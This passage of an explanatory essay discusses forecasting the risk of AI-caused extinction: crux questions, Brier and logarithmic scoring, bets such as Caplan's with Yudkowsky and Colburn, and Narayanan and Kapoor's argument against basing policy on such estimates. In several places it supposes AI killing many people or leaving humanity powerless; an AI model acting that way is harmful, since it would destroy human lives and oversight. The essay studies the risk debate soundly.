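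To test the step from capability to catastrophe, forecasters need questions about what capable systems do and how people respond. One of the study's questions was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. A yes would raise the sceptics' median estimate of the risk to 1.3 percent. They gave a yes only about a 0.25 percent chance, so a no would barely change their estimate. Most of the evidence that could change a sceptic's mind about this step would come from events that everyone hopes to avoid.

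### Scoring a very small probability

Forecasters need a reason to say what they really think. Suppose a person thinks the chance of rain is 0.2, and a judge fines her by the distance between her forecast and the result, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If she says 0.2, her expected fine is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If she says 0, her expected fine is 0.2, so she does better by exaggerating her confidence that it won't rain.

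A proper scoring rule gives a person the best expected score for stating her true credence. The Brier score does this by squaring the distance. If her credence is p and she states f, her expected fine is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what she says, and the squared term is smallest when f equals p. In the rain example, she expects a fine of 0.16 if she is honest and 0.2 if she says 0. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, uses the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic scale to measure a question's value because they thought that moving from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is often more significant than moving from 15 to 18 percent.

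Both rules encourage honesty, but a single result can't show which of two low forecasts was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 0.1 percent chance, another gives it 3 percent, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0009, practically the same. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower forecast is 0.999 / 0.97, or about 1.03, so a judge who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the lower one by 50.7 percent to 49.3. If the disaster does happen, the ratio is 30 in favour of the higher forecast.

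The judge could do better with many similar, independent cases, but humanity can go extinct only once. About a hundred cases without a disaster would give a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of the lower forecast. If the forecasts were about dams, 1,000 dams would settle the matter, since one forecaster would expect a single failure and the other would expect thirty.

Extinction also weakens the incentive to forecast honestly. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, so a forecaster who cares only about the scores she receives should give it a probability of 0 whatever she believes. Organisers can get around this by rewarding her for predicting what another group of careful forecasters will say, but then her forecast is only as good as theirs.

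Scoring works much better on a crux where the two sides gave very different forecasts. On the METR question, the sceptics' median was 1 percent and the worried group's was 25 percent. A yes would favour the worried group by 25 to 1, and a no would favour the sceptics by 0.99 / 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1. A yes would be good evidence that the worried group understood AI's abilities better, but the two sides' estimates of the risk of catastrophe would still be far apart.

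### Betting on the end of the world

A bet can show that someone means what he says. An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work, because the person who predicted it can never collect. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes how the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky solved this problem in 2017. Caplan, the optimist of the two, paid Yudkowsky at the start. Yudkowsky can spend the money in the meantime, and if the world doesn't end before 1 January 2030, he repays Caplan twice as much, adjusted for inflation.

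In 2026 Caplan made the same bet with Greg Colburn. He paid Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500 in constant dollars if the world still exists on the same date. Ignoring interest, Colburn gains on average only if the chance of the world ending by then is above 50 percent. Someone who put the chance at 20 percent, which most people would find terrifying, should therefore take Caplan's side. The bet shows whether someone thinks extinction by 2030 is more likely than not, but it doesn't distinguish moderate worry from none.

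Adjusting the odds doesn't help much with small probabilities. Suppose the optimist gives extinction a 0.1 percent chance and the pessimist gives it 3 percent. If the optimist pays $100 now, he needs to get back more than 100 / 0.999, or $100.10, and the pessimist would agree to repay up to 100 / 0.97, or $103.09. Any repayment between those figures suits them both if they ignore interest. But over several years, interest would matter far more than their disagreement about extinction.

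Caplan points out that he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy his last years, and thinks that anyone who took the prediction seriously would. A bank, like Caplan, can't collect after the end of the world, and it would usually charge less than the bet does, since repaying double in under four years amounts to at least 19 percent a year above inflation. His point has some force against a person who is nearly certain that the end will come by 2030, but much less against someone who thinks the chance is 20 percent and so expects an 80 percent chance of having to repay the loan. A person can also be almost sure of extinction but quite unsure of the date, and heavy borrowing could then leave him bankrupt in 2035. Or he may have nothing he especially wants to buy.

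Caplan also has to trust the pessimist to repay him, but they should easily be able to tell who won. Under the original terms, the world has not ended if "there are still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". Those terms also mean that Caplan wins even if AI kills nine people in ten, or leaves everyone alive but powerless.

The astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker had more trouble settling their bet. In 2017 they bet on Rees's prediction that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. UnHerd put the stake at $400. Covid-19 then killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020 alone. Rees wins if the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, and Pinker wins if the virus passed naturally from animals to people.

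The bet was still unsettled in June 2021, after its deadline had passed, when Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, considered whether it was time to decide a winner. The writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, said that he would once have gladly taken Pinker's side but now thought Rees had won. The terms specified how many casualties there had to be and when, but not how much evidence of a laboratory accident would be enough. The two could have agreed in 2017 to accept a particular panel's verdict, or to cancel the bet if the cause remained in doubt after a certain date.

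### Whether the numbers should guide policy

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can base a probability on how often similar things have happened, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a well-tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that there are no similar cases and no such theory for extinction from AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that she can tell one tiny probability from another. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile over a wide range of estimates, and oppose burdensome restrictions that make sense only if the risk is high.

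The institute's studies give them a good deal of support. People's accuracy on short-term questions didn't predict their views about extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, initial estimates ranged from 0.0000001 percent to 3 percent even within the sceptical group, a thirty-million-fold difference. Scoring small probabilities would take far more cases than anyone will ever have.

One reply is that the objection applies equally to low estimates. If nobody can justify 25 percent, nobody can justify 0.1 percent either, and a government that leaves AI alone because it has no reliable estimate is acting as though the risk were low. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a government needs a good reason to restrict people, and doesn't need one to leave them free. But that answer puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Justifying this means weighing the harms of restricting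 AI against the harms of leaving it alone, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely the disaster is.

Their advice works well for cheap precautions. Suppose a siren below the dam would cost 0.2 million and would prevent 20 million of the losses if the dam failed. The siren is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 1 percent, so residents whose estimates range from 2 to 28 percent can buy it without settling their argument. Draining the reservoir is worthwhile only if the chance is above 2.5 percent. A resident who says 2 percent and one who says 5.9 percent will disagree about whether to drain it, and the town has to choose one option.

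Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought that the exact probability of an AI catastrophe didn't matter. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another said that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity calls for the same response as a 25 percent chance. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that policy shouldn't wait for a precise estimate. The argument still depends on the rough size of the risk, though, because nobody would say the same of a one in a billion chance.

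A government can also base a policy on the answer to a crux, which is usually easier to forecast and check than extinction. Before the drilling starts, the engineer and the resident who knows about the water main can agree to drain the reservoir if the driller finds seepage and leave it full if he doesn't. They will both put the risk at 21.6 percent if he finds seepage and 2 percent if he doesn't, and draining is worthwhile above 2.5 percent. The resident who believes in the fault will want to drain the reservoir either way.
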